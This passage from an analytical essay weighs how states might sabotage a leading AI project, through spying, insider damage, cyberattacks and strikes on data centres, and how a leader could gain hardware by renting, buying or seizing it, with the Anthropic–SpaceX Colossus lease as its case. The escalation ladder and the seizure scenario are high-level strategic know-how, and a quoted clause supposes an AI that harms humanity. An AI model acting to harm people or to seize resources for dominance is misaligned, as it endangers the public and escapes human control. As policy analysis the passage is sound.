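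The sabotage would come in steps. A state would first spy on the project, then use hackers or insiders to damage its training runs without admitting it. After that it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to disrupt that this deterrence already exists in rough form. To make it safer, they want governments to tell each other what would trigger an attack, build data centres far from cities and possibly allow inspections.

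Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. With AI, a government has to strike first, based on a guess about what is happening inside a data centre. The photographs show the chillers but not what the chips are computing. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most recent progress, the problem is worse, because a software breakthrough may leave no trace outside. There is also no obvious threshold for a strike. A government may wait too long for certainty, or act early and start a war with a nuclear power over an ordinary product launch.

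Sabotage may also do too little to slow the leader. If SpaceX rebuilt Colossus 2 at its original speed, the first part would take about eight months and the rest would take 16. That delay would wipe out a six-month lead if the leader relied on that one site. But a finished AI model is a file, and its owner can run copies elsewhere, including at sites outside the 44% of computing power that Epoch AI tracks.

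Some of these objections are weaker when the leader is building hardware. A robot factory is easier to detect than a training run, takes longer and can't be backed up. Rivals would have months to notice it, debate it and threaten it before it produced anything. A foreign power therefore has a better chance of deterring an industrial build-up than of deterring the software explosion that might come before it. If a company were building at home, its own government could send inspectors or cut off the power instead of bombing it.

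### Using hardware that already exists

These construction times matter less if the leader can get hardware that somebody else has built. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which would provide more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips "within the month", according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. xAI, which builds faster than almost anyone, had taken 15 months to bring Colossus 1 to roughly that size. By November Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing power through 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

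A company that rents hardware can lose it almost as quickly. Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reported that Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that he also said SpaceX might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce. Computing power would be scarcest when an AI leader began pulling ahead of its rivals.

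The two companies have since changed the terms. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side can now give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on another, so SpaceX could have some of the chips back by early April. Musk also wrote that SpaceX may reclaim them if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", although Fortune (2026) noted that the press release didn't mention such a clause. SpaceX also develops a competing AI, Grok, and would probably take a broad view of harm if Anthropic were about to dominate the industry.

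Buying is more secure, because a company would still own the plant after its AI lead had gone. SpaceX keeps finding buildings to convert, most recently a former Spam warehouse that Musk expected to have running as a data centre in December. A company with Anthropic's cash could buy a car plant and begin converting it to make robots. However, competition regulators can take months to review a large purchase, and the conversion would still take 6 to 10 months and require a supply of reducers.

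Governments can get hardware fastest, by seizing it. A state that seized a working data centre would have its chips the same day, whereas renting takes weeks and building takes months, even for a builder as fast as xAI. The state would also need the engineers to stay, or AI good enough to replace them. It could then keep the site after its rivals had caught up in AI, because it would have no landlord and would control the police who might otherwise evict it.
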